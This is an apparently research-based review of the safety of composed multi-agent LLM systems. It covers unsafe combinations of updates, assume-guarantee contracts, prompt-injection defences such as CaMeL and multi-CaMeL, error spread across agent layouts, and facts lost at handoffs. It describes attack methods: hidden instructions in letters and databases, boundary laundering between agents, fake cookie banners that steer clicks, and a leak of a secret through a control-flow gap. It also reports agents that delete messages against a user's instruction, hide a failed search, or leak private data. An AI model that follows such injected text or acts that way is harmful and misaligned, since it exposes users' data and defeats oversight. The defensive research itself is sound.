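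For each request and pair of updates, the researchers ran four versions of the agent: the original, one with each update alone, and one with both. They counted a case only if the first three versions were safe and neither update alone stopped the agent from doing its task. They did the same with sets of three updates, where seven versions had to be safe before they tried all three together. The agents worked in three existing test environments.

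| Test environment | Eligible cases with two updates | Unsafe with both | Eligible cases with three updates | Unsafe only with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Too few to test | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

In the 18 failures with three updates, every pair had passed, so an inspector who tested all the pairs would have approved each of these agents. None of the cases involved an attacker.

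The percentages are a poor guide to how often this happens in practice, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using them that way. The banking cases, for example, all came from 60 versions of one refund request and a pool of 11 updates, so the 22 failures may reflect only a few underlying interactions. The agents also ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025. But the study is strong evidence that such failures exist, because it excludes any case in which one of the updates was unsafe on its own.

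Combinations can also fail at the level of protocols, the shared rules for how agents call tools or pass tasks to one another. Companies often connect two protocols through a bridge, a program that carries requests from one to the other. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) presents formal models of five ways of joining protocols and sets 21 security requirements for the combinations. A model checker, a program that explores every sequence of steps a small model allows, found violations of 20 of them.

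In one kind of failure, a protocol requires the user's consent for a sensitive operation, but the bridge sends the request through a second protocol that has no consent step. In another, instructions hidden in a tool's output cross the bridge and cause an agent in the other protocol to pass on more authority than it received. Zheng and Zhang report that nobody could detect any of the 20 violations by studying one protocol at a time. None of the protocols specifies what a bridge must do to keep its operations secure, so an inspector had no rule to check.

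This is weaker evidence about safe parts than Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because the parts were not safe on their own. Zheng and Zhang found 33 violations of their security principles when they examined the five protocols separately. The models are also very small, with two or three agents and two capabilities. A violation in a small model still shows a gap in the rules as modelled, but a product may close that gap with its own protections.

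Dangerous combinations can also arise without anyone building a composed system. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that testing models individually for misuse is inadequate, because people can misuse several models together even when each is safe. In that case the user combines the models, so no developer has a diagram of the whole system.

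### Promises between components

Engineers have a method for joining parts that depend on each other, known as assume-guarantee reasoning. Each component gets a contract that states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it promises in return. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard notation ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩, which means that component C guarantees G as long as A is true. Contracts for the bank's three agents might look like this:

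| Component | Assumes | Promises |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | The customer's documents list every owner correctly | The summary gives every owner and percentage in the documents |
| Research agent | The summary gives every owner and percentage, and the registers and sanctions lists are correct | The report names the people behind every large stake and gives a correct sanctions result for each |
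| Decision agent | The report gives all of these results correctly | It opens an account only if every result is clear |

The proof starts by supposing that the customer's documents, the registers and the sanctions lists are correct. Correct documents satisfy the intake agent's assumption, so its summary lists every owner. With that list and correct registers and sanctions lists, the research agent produces a report that covers everyone behind a large stake. This satisfies the decision agent's assumption, so that agent opens an account only if all these people are clear. The bank therefore never opens an account for a company in which a sanctioned person has a large stake.

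No component can guarantee the two remaining assumptions, that the customer's documents are correct and that the outside registers and lists are too. With the contracts in place, the bank has two specific risks instead of a vague worry about the whole system, and it can decide how much to spend on each.

Contracts also make a system easier to change. If the bank replaces its research agent, it only has to test the new one against the middle row. According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), engineers can also reuse the guarantees they have established for a group of tools, but they must still check that the group is compatible with each new combination. If an outside condition changes, such as a payment provider's access policy, they can find every contract that relies on it.

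In the bank's line of contracts, each agent relies only on earlier ones. Agents that rely on each other need more care. Suppose the bank wants every customer to pass at least one identity check, either a video call by the intake agent or an address check by the research agent. Adalat and colleagues analyse a problem with the same structure. If each agent must ensure that a check happens regardless of what the other does, both must always run their own, although one would be enough. But if the research agent promises to always check the address, the intake agent can safely skip the call.

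Now suppose that each agent relies on the other. The intake agent skips the call because it assumes the research agent will check the address, and the research agent skips the address check because it assumes the intake agent has made the call. The customer gets no check, even though both contracts are true as written. Each contract guarantees only that the customer is covered if the other agent acts, so the two together do not prove that either agent acts.

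One solution is to order the promises so that no agent relies on a later one. Another is to check all the promises together. Adalat and colleagues do this by restricting each agent to actions chosen so that no combination of them can break any of the promises, now or later. They tested the method on learning agents in six simulated environments. It requires a model with a finite number of states, and nobody has such a model for an open-ended conversation with a bank customer.

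Some circular promises are harmless. Suppose several agents edit a customer record, one at a time, and each promises to leave the record in a valid format if it was valid before the edit. If the record starts out valid, the first agent leaves it valid for the second, the second for the third, and so on, so the record stays valid.

### When an assumption is false

A contract guarantees nothing once its assumption is false. In the holding company case, the intake agent broke its promise by leaving the 26% stake out of its summary. This made the research agent's assumption false, so the research agent broke no promise by checking only the names it had received. The decision agent's assumption was also false. The whole system therefore lost its guarantee, although two of the three agents still kept to their contracts.

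Recording which kind of failure has occurred helps engineers find its cause. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents a method that does this by checking an agent's tool calls against its contract as the agent works. In one example, an agent assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and promises to keep refunds within the authorised limit. The method treats an invalid authorisation as a failed assumption and a refund over the limit as a broken promise. An engineer who sees a failed assumption knows to check the service before changing the agent.

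The best place to test an assumption is the interface where one component starts to rely on another. The program that checks the bank's intake summaries could also require the ownership percentages to add up to 100. If the intake agent left out the holding company, the total would be 74%, and the program would stop the case.

The proof also depends on each component meeting its specification, which is hard to establish for a language model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an unresolved trade-off. Formal methods can give guarantees but scale badly, while looser methods, such as having another language model judge a plan, scale well but give no formal guarantee. Most of the surveyed methods that check a plan before an agent carries it out require a finite workflow specified in advance.

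Ordinary software can enforce some promises whatever the model does. The bank's software, for instance, can refuse to open an account unless the report contains a clear result for every person it names. For the other promises, the bank has to rely on tests. If each of the three agents breaks its promise in at most 1% of cases when its assumption is true, the failures add up to at most 3%, so all three promises hold in at least 97% of cases. This holds even if the agents tend to fail on the same customers. With twenty agents in a line, the same calculation guarantees only 80%. It also assumes that real cases resemble the test cases, and an agent that receives unusual reports from its neighbour may fail much more often.

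### Harms and rules that nobody listed

If an inspector has named a forbidden result and listed the rules that lead to it, a proof can identify the permissions that create the risk, the agents that hold them and the rule that joins them. The bank can then take away a permission, guard the rule, or use isolation to keep the capabilities from being combined while the agents work. Wang and colleagues built a checker that does the first step, locating the risk, whenever someone installs a skill. It pools the capabilities of all the installed skills and looks for the ten forbidden combinations, which takes less than a millisecond. Because it examines the whole set, it also finds combinations spread across three skills. But it can find only those ten, and only if the capability labels are correct.

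A missing rule can make a correct calculation give the wrong answer. Suppose the bank forbids disclosing private data and gives no agent both customer files and general network access. The research agent can read the files and search company registers. Each search query goes to someone else's server, so if the agent includes a customer's passport number in a query, it discloses private data. The closure will still look safe unless the inspector's list has a rule that an agent able to read files and search registers can disclose private data.

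A harm may also be missing from the forbidden set. Suppose the research agent marks a result as unclear whenever a document is in a language it reads badly, and the decision agent refuses every unclear case. Both agents keep to their contracts, but together they turn away nearly every business with foreign papers, and no proof about sanctioned owners would reveal this. Harms that build up through repeated feedback are even harder to list, because they depend on how the agents behave over time as well as on what they can do.

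Software can help find missing rules. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that records which parts of a harness have worked together before. When an update arrives, the monitor proposes new combinations similar to the old ones, and a small language model discards the implausible ones. Whenever all the parts of a remaining combination are active at once, the monitor checks the agent's next action before it takes effect. In the banking tests, the monitor checked about a third of the actions, which reduced the failures from 22 to 2 and added 33 seconds to each task. Checking every action reduced the failures to 1 but added 104 seconds.

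## Which designs have confined failures in practice?

The best evidence that architecture can confine a failure comes from defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads during a task. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in an email as if the user had written it. Developers can train models to resist such attacks or filter out suspicious text, but both methods fail when a model doesn't detect the attack. Some newer designs instead arrange a system's components so that outside text cannot determine which actions the system takes. The evidence that a good layout stops ordinary mistakes from spreading is weaker, and some of it conflicts.

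### Planning before reading

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is the best known of these designs. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes how it builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to split an agent into two language models. A planner chooses the actions and never sees outside text, while a reader handles outside text and has no tools.

Suppose an employee at the bank asks the system to read a letter from Harlow Trading and email the company a list of the documents it still has to provide. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain CaMeL's method, which would work like this:

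1. The planner sees the request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, finds the email address in it, looks up the missing documents and sends the list.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the letter without showing it to the planner.
3. To find the address, the interpreter gives the letter to the reader, which can only return a value for the program to store.
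4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels, so the label on the address shows that it came from the letter.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or blocks it.

Suppose an attacker has added a line to the letter asking for the whole customer file. The line cannot add a step to the program, because the planner finished before the letter was opened. It may still cause the reader to return the attacker's address, and the attacker would then receive the list of missing documents. The bank could prevent this with a policy that allows emails only to addresses in its own records, but that would also block a genuine new address.

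*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's basic guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that the choice and order of tool calls follow a plan based only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. The plan may contain branches. If it says to alert a manager when the letter is a complaint and file the letter otherwise, the letter can affect which of these happens, but it cannot cause anything else.

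Because the plan exists before any tool runs, software can also check it for mistakes. Nikolaou and colleagues' system turns the plan into a map of possible states and uses a model checker to test rules such as "isolating a computer from the network requires approval". If some path through the plan breaks a rule, the checker returns that path, which makes the risk explicit, and the planner tries again. The map allows loops to repeat any number of times, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe plan.

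### What separation stops, and what checking costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) sorted attacks by what it would take to stop them. They used the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, pairing 16 user requests with 9 attacks for a total of 144 pairs. In 97 pairs, the attack needs an action that a plan for the request would never contain, such as a payment when the user wants a summary of recent spending. Planning before reading is generally enough to stop these attacks. In the other 47, the plan may already include the kind of action the attacker wants, so the attack could succeed just by changing a value, such as the payee's account number.

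When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policies, a few attacks succeeded. With one model, an attack from the harder group succeeded in 3 of 141 runs. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary tasks, about half as many as without them.

*SPA* (2026), which describes another system that plans first, found a similar imbalance across all of AgentDojo. With label checks off, 4 of 949 attacks succeeded. Turning the checks on stopped those four but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53% to 29%, mostly because the checks blocked outside data from sensitive tool calls. Some of the other 945 attacks might have failed against an unprotected agent too. Even so, both studies suggest that using label checks to stop the last few attacks means losing many ordinary tasks. A bank might accept that trade-off for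 payments but not for searches.

Garby and colleagues built a successor called Randori to reduce this drawback. Its label checks are always on, but a plan may include an "endorse" step that accepts a specific piece of outside data as trustworthy. Randori completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies, and only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs went wrong. A machine-checked proof shows that, for plans that endorse nothing, changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the probabilities of any trusted result, except by preventing the program from finishing. This guarantee is stronger than control-flow integrity, which lets untrusted data choose between branches.

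Both of Randori's failures involved the same user task and the same attack. The user asked the agent to read a text file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The original CaMeL evaluation included the same case but classed it as outside the threats CaMeL was meant to stop. Labelling the text as coming from the file does not establish whether the payment is genuine. The bank could at least locate this risk before the agent opens the file, because the endorse step is visible in the plan.

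A planner can also write a plan so general that the guarantee offers very little protection. In two of Garby and colleagues' trials, with the policies off, the user asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop with an instruction for each available tool, so the program could do almost anything the file requested. The attack succeeded without adding a step to the plan.

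The ordinary code may contain mistakes as well. Garby and colleagues describe a program that leaks whether an account balance is above some threshold:

- It starts with two variables, *tmp* and *rich*, both true.
- If the balance is high, it sets *tmp* to false.
- If *tmp* is still true, it sets *rich* to false.
- If *rich* is true, it sends an email.

When the balance is high, the program skips the line that changes *rich*. CaMeL's interpreter labels a variable only when a line that changes it runs, so *rich* never gets a secret label and the email goes out. Its arrival reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also reruns programs that fail, and each failure can reveal one more bit of a secret.

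### Keeping the guarantee across a handoff

Running CaMeL on each agent does not protect a system of several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL without policies. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The database contained an attacker's instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

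The database agent and the orchestrator both handled the records as data, so the instruction didn't reach either planner. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and passed it to its planner, which added a step to email the data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another. They prove that it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data, even when each agent is safe on its own. The proof assumes that users can make ordinary requests, such as fetching something with one tool and passing it to another.

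Multi-CaMeL gives every handoff two channels, one for instructions and one for data that is hidden from the receiving planner. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels as it moves. The notification agent's planner would receive only a request to send Julie the attached summary.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and design:

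| Model | Attacks succeeding with no CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that succeeded against individually protected agents used boundary laundering. The newer models resisted nearly all the attacks without help, but the attacks in the test were fixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which people who adapted their attacks succeeded against every leading model. Newer models may therefore still need this kind of architecture, because control-flow integrity does not depend on how cleverly an attack is worded.

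Stronger models lost less performance. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Separating the channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output for the median AgentDojo task.

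Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, whereas an unprotected agent can add a step after seeing a result. Some agents also returned data for a slightly different machine or date range from the one requested, and the parent's program continued without detecting the mismatch. The bank's research agent could still look up Harlow Traders instead of Harlow Trading, because the guarantee covers which tools the system uses, not whether it looks up the right company.

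Multi-CaMeL's proof covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one parent. Nobody has extended it to peers that message each other freely or to agents that share files.

### Planning without seeing the screen

An agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing is harder to protect in this way, since it normally looks at the screen before each action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write the whole plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo.

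Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the test tasks when it could view the screen freely. With the planner isolated, the system completed 31 of these (28%) on the first attempt. Foerster and colleagues report retaining up to 57% of performance, but they count a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded, and a user would need a way to tell which attempt had succeeded. The isolated system used 1.88 times as much text as the unprotected agent.

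Foerster and colleagues call the remaining weakness branch steering. Many plans include a step to close any cookie banner, so an attacker can design an advertisement that looks like one. The model reading the screen reports a banner, the program clicks on it, and the browser opens the attacker's site, all exactly as the plan allows. Policies are little help because a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning. The team tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm what the first had reported, but their attacks got past both checks.

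### Placing the checks outside the agent

CaMeL's protection depends on keeping its planner away from hostile text. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) is designed to remain secure even if an attacker fully controls the agent. When the agent asks for a sensitive document, a trusted program gives it a reference number and a short summary, and keeps the original. To act, the agent proposes a complete request, such as emailing invoice 42 to a named manager. If a policy engine approves the request, a separate executor checks that nothing has changed before carrying it out. Only the executor can reach the email service, so the agent cannot change the recipient after approval and still get the email sent.

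With GPT-4o-mini, this defence reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 31.5% to 0.64%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. On a second test, which also counts secrets passed between agents, the share of cases with a leak fell from 94% to 3.2%. Another defence, Faramesh, stopped every attack in a third test, but agents using it leaked secrets as often as unprotected agents in the second. Blocking harmful actions does not stop an agent from passing on a secret it has already read.

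*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests outside enforcement more strictly. It inserts the malicious tool call directly, so the result depends mainly on the enforcement and not on whether the model falls for an attack. Its enforcement lowered task success by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) relies on a compiler, the program that checks and translates the code an agent writes. The design assumes that the model may be helping the attacker, and the compiler rejects code that could send classified data to an unauthorised place. Garby and colleagues cite results in which this system resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks, although it does not separate the planner from the reader.

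All these designs still need a model to make some decisions, and each leaves some harms out:

| Design | What ordinary code enforces | What a model decides | Harms left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL and multi-CaMeL | Tool calls follow the plan and any policies | What to plan, and what a text says | False data, or a bad choice between planned branches |
| Randori | Label checks at sensitive tools | Which outside data to endorse | Forged content that the plan endorses |
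| CaMeL for screens | Clicks and typing follow the plan | What is on the screen | Fake buttons and pop-ups |
| SecureClaw | Only approved requests take effect, and originals stay out of reach | Which requests to propose | Permitted actions aimed at the wrong person, and secrets in summaries |
| Ordinary orchestrator | Permissions and channels | How to divide the work, and whether results are right | Any mistake the orchestrator accepts |

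### Do some layouts stop mistakes from spreading?

A mistake can travel through permitted channels without any attacker. If the bank's research agent misreads a company register, its report will carry the error to the decision agent. An orchestrator might catch it, and the figures most favourable to that idea come from Kim and colleagues, who compared five layouts across nine models and six sets of tasks:

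| Layout | Error amplification | Tasks completed | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Peers who debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Orchestrator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Orchestrator with links between peers | 5.1 | 45.2% | 44.3 |

The second column estimates how much extra computation coordination failures cause, based on the amount of text in records of the agents' work. It does not show that independent agents make 17 times as many errors as a single agent. The failure rates are much closer together. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. For the orchestrator layout, the ratio is 1.01. Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this kind of ratio. They also found that error amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance once they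 accounted for other features of the layouts.

The orchestrator therefore did better than agents working in isolation, but no better on average than a single agent, and it took nearly four times as many turns. Its effect varied by type of error. A single agent failed to use a fact it had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% under an orchestrator, which is encouraging for cases like the lost ownership stake. Adding links between the peers raised the rate of coordination failures from 1.8% to 12.4%.

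Performance also fell on tasks other than planning in Minecraft. All four multi-agent layouts did worse than a single agent at fixing software, by 2% to 15% in relative terms. The orchestrator did 19% worse on command-line tasks, and independent agents did 35% worse on web research. Kim and colleagues' most robust finding is that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Today's models exceed that rate on many more tasks than the 2025 models in the study, so if the pattern still holds, better performance is now a weaker reason to divide work among agents.

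Other researchers have deliberately made one agent faulty to see how its error spreads. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) started with 500 questions that a group of agents had answered correctly. The researchers told one agent to give a wrong answer and measured how often the group's final answer became wrong too. They first linked every agent to every other, then removed links at random until only a chain remained. The error spread most in the fully linked group, and the chain reduced its effect by up to 19%.

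This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' results, in which agents with no links to each other did worst. Much of the difference probably comes from the tests. The 2025 experiment kept only questions that the group had already answered correctly, so messages could spread the new error but had no earlier errors to correct. Kim and colleagues measured the spread and correction of errors together, and their system combined the independent agents' answers without comparing them first. Both results would fit the studies cited in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026), in which a moderate number of links works best because it slows errors but still lets useful information through.

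*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* also points out that agents working on different parts of a task provide no redundancy. In the 500-question experiment, several agents answered each question, so good answers could outweigh a bad one. At the bank, only the research agent searches the sanctions lists, so there is no second answer to compare with its own.

### The cost of a hub

A central agent, or hub, can stop a worker agent's error from reaching the other workers, but an error in the hub reaches all of them. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) compared the two cases by planting an error in either the hub or a worker. In a system built with LangGraph, a popular toolkit for agents, an error planted in the hub made the whole system fail every time, while an error planted in a worker spread only if the hub accepted it.

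The paper explains the difference with a simple model of how an error begins to spread. It gives each agent a score such that the score, multiplied by a growth factor λ shared by all agents, equals the sum of the scores of the agent's neighbours. An error grows fastest at first if it starts at the agent with the highest score. For example, a hub with score h might have eight workers, each with a score of 1. A worker's only neighbour is the hub, so λ = h. The hub has eight neighbours, so λh = 8. Substituting h for λ gives h² = 8, so the hub's score is about 2.8 times a worker's. Adding workers raises the hub's score and makes the hub more dangerous. The model leaves out whether the hub checks what it receives, which may matter more than the number of links.

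According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an error may stay local if the orchestrator compares its workers' findings with independent evidence, but it becomes global if the orchestrator sends the same false premise to every worker. Such checks may also explain why a hierarchy was more robust than a flat discussion in earlier experiments with faulty agents, which *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* summarises. A sound orchestrator can correct a faulty worker, though workers can rarely correct the orchestrator when it is the one at fault.

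Records of failed runs suggest that hubs often miss the evidence they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through 95 such runs. In 90% of the failures of Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator, the system never used evidence in the record that contradicted the error. In 20% of CaptainAgent's failures, the manager had given its group the wrong task at the start. These figures cover only failed runs. They leave out any runs that succeeded because a hub caught an error, so they don't measure how often hubs work.

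CaMeL's planner is a kind of hub too. Keeping outside text away from it protects it from attackers, but also prevents it from detecting that a report is about the wrong company. A program that compares registration numbers would catch that mistake. If no such rule covers the evidence, a model has to read the text, and the bank must then decide what that model is allowed to change.

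## Does dividing the work create failures of its own?

Dividing a task gives agents two new ways to fail. One agent may learn something important and not pass it on to the next, or every agent may assume that another will check the whole result. Both failures can happen without an attacker or a faulty component. Researchers have measured both by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to several agents running on the same model. The results vary greatly between models and tasks, and several remedies that seemed sensible made little difference.

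### Facts lost at handoffs

Li and Wang's bank compliance test, the source of the 26% stake example, has 100 task variants built from five scenarios. In most, the right decision depends on a fact that the agents have to get from the customer or their tools. Li and Wang ran the variants with a single agent, a pipeline, and an orchestrator with subagents, using the same tools and policy text each time. They then searched the handoffs for the key terms of every such fact that an agent had found, and counted a fact as carried only if its terms appeared in every handoff on its path.

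These are the results for facts that had to cross two boundaries in the divided layouts:

| Layout | Qwen2.5-32B: found | Lost | gpt-4.1-mini: found | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 16 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Pipeline | 16 | 9 (56%) | 30 | 1 (3%) |
| Orchestrator | 26 | 22 (85%) | 18 | 1 (6%) |

With Qwen2.5-32B, the weaker model, the orchestrator layout found the most facts. Li and Wang think this is because delegating the work led to more targeted questions. But only 4 of the 26 facts remained after the handoffs, so the decision was based on fewer facts than in either of the other layouts.

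The lost facts led the bank to escalate too few cases of one kind and too many of another. In one scenario, the customer's company has a hidden owner, and the bank must check that person and refer the case to a compliance officer. Under the orchestrator, Qwen2.5-32B lost this kind of fact in 8 of 10 cases, so nobody checked the owner. In another scenario, the customer has the same name as a politically exposed person, someone whose public position obliges banks to take extra care. A different date of birth and nationality show that the customer is someone else, and the bank's policy is then not to escalate. The agents lost these details in 14 of 16 cases, so the match still looked unresolved and they escalated the case unnecessarily. Making the bank's decision agent more cautious would reduce the first error but increase the second.

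The study has serious limits. All 26 facts found under the orchestrator come from variants of those two scenarios. The stronger model lost one fact in each divided layout, which is too few to show that division affected it. Searching for key terms may also count a paraphrase as a loss. Both models are old, and only 8 of the 596 runs in the main comparison (1.3%) finished the job, broke no critical rule and escalated correctly. The single agent has no handoffs, so its count of lost facts is zero by construction, but it could still ignore a fact it had found. The experiment shows where facts disappear, but it can't show that division made the bank's final decisions worse.

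Stronger models may not remove the problem. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models from two providers on knowledge that the agents first had to work out from evidence. Every model lost some of this knowledge at handoffs, and where the loss occurred depended on the limit of what each model could work out. Most of the loss came from summarising an earlier summary instead of the original evidence. A better model may therefore pass on today's bank cases reliably but still lose information in the hardest cases it can handle.

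A single agent can lose facts in a similar way when its task is long. Its record eventually grows too large for the model to read at once, so the software replaces the older part with a summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes a user who told an agent not to delete any messages and to wait for confirmation. The summary left out these instructions, and the agent deleted three messages. A single agent's advantage over a team is greatest when the model can still read the whole case at once.

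### How common is lost information?

Lost information looks like a minor problem in the best-known classification of multi-agent failures. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, identified 14 failure modes in 1,642 records from seven multi-agent systems, and sorted them into three categories:

- problems in the system's design, such as badly specified roles (44.2% of failures);
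- misalignment between agents, such as ignoring what another agent wrote (32.3%);
- missing or inadequate checks of the result (23.5%).

Cemri and colleagues counted failures of every kind, and withholding information from another agent made up only 0.85% of them. This is compatible with Li and Wang's 85%, which is a share only of cases where an agent had found a decisive fact that then had to cross two boundaries. Omissions are also hard to spot in a record unless the reader already knows what should have been there, as Li and Wang did because they had put the fact into the task.

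Cemri and colleagues argue that better communication protocols are often not enough. Two changes to the design of the systems they studied raised success rates by 9.4% and 15.6%. Their models are now old, but *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points in a similar direction. It classified 3,211 failed discussions between agents and found that failures to repair, verify or properly agree on answers outweighed isolated first errors.

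*AppSci-Bench* (2026) measured how often details are lost between agents in more ordinary work. Seven models each acted as an orchestrator that built AI applications with a coding subagent, which saw only what the orchestrator wrote to it. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had a detail that the code needed but never passed it on. This is a lower bound, because the researchers attributed the failure to the subagent if the detail arrived after it had written the code. Most of the losses occurred in a compliance review task, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others.

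Information can also get lost when a subagent reports back. In one case from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a subagent could not open a web page because the site blocked automated visitors. It did not report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. If the bank's research agent says only that it found nothing, the decision agent can't tell whether the search worked.

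### Facts that arrive without their rules

A summary may keep a fact but drop the restriction on how agents may use it. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 scenarios. In one, an agent learns that someone has an appointment with an immigration lawyer and that the coordinator must not hear about it. The next agent needs to know when the person is free, but not what the appointment is for.

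When the researchers limited summaries to 25 words, 25% to 39% of the rules vanished completely, depending on the model, but none of the facts needed for the task did. Relabelling the rules as instructions instead of context made no consistent difference.

The researchers then gave agents the private information with different versions of the rule. Without any rule, GPT-5-mini revealed the information in 48 of 48 cases and DeepSeek-R1-32B in 37. With an explicit rule, they revealed it in 2 cases and 1 case, respectively. In a separate test of the rule's wording, "use discretion" still led to 35 and 24 exact disclosures in 48 cases, while "do not disclose" reduced these to 2 for each model.

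Dividing the work was not the main cause of these leaks. When the researchers gave one agent the entire conversation, including every rule, GPT-5-mini leaked in 20 of 48 cases and DeepSeek in 11. Both leaked much less when given a short handoff and an explicit rule. A stronger model leaked only once with the whole conversation, although it too dropped many rules when it had to write a 25-word summary. A handoff can therefore protect information better than full access, as long as it includes the rule.

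A low leak count at the end of a chain of agents can hide the loss of rules along the way. Over three handoffs in which agents recalled only part of the earlier notes, many more rules disappeared, but leaks sometimes became rarer because the later summaries had also dropped the secret.

### Do structured handoffs work?

A structured handoff replaces free text with a fixed form, like the one where the bank's intake agent had to list every owner and percentage. Li and Wang suggest this remedy but don't test it. Later experiments suggest that the form helps little by itself, and that the benefit comes from software that checks or enforces its contents.

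Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, ran the most direct test. An orchestrator reads a user's request and writes a handoff to two workers and to a merging agent, which makes the final decision. Each request contains two mandatory requirements, preferences, background sentences and a withdrawn draft that resembles a rule. The preferences conflict with one requirement, so agents that lose that requirement and follow the preferences will break it. That requirement also involves settings from both workers, so neither can satisfy it alone.

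In the most elaborate version, the orchestrator copies each requirement word for word and translates it into a rule that a program can evaluate, such as a limit on the sum of two settings. The software discards any requirement whose quotation doesn't appear in the request, then signs the list cryptographically to detect later changes. A program tests the merging agent's decision against every rule. If the decision breaks one, the agent gets one chance to correct it before the system refuses to act.

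With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 48 tasks and no attacker, the results were:

| Handoff | Correct decision | Broke a requirement | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Fixed form | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Fixed form, with a model checking the decision | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Signed rules, with a program checking the decision | 43.8% | 14.6% | 41.7% |
| The same, with a perfect list of rules | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

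The form alone prevented only three bad decisions in 48 tasks. Adding the rules and the program turned another twenty bad decisions into refusals but did not change the number of correct decisions. A bank may be satisfied with that, since it can send refused cases to a compliance officer, but it would need enough officers to handle about four in ten cases.

When the researchers supplied a perfect list of rules, no decision broke a requirement. The remaining failures therefore came from the orchestrator's own list, which captured about 85% of the requirements. The program can check that every quotation is genuine, but it can't detect whether the orchestrator omitted or mistranslated one. An attacker can exploit the same weakness. One malicious line inserted before the signing step raised the failure rate from 14.6% to 37.5%, and two other models did even worse.

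The results for those two models also raise doubts about using the full procedure everywhere. Without an attacker, gpt-oss-20b broke a requirement in 2.8% of cases with the plain form and 11.1% with the signed rules. For gemma-4-12b, the rates were 8.3% and 16.7%. Chen and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, but the results suggest that a model that handles the plain form well may gain nothing from the extra translation step.

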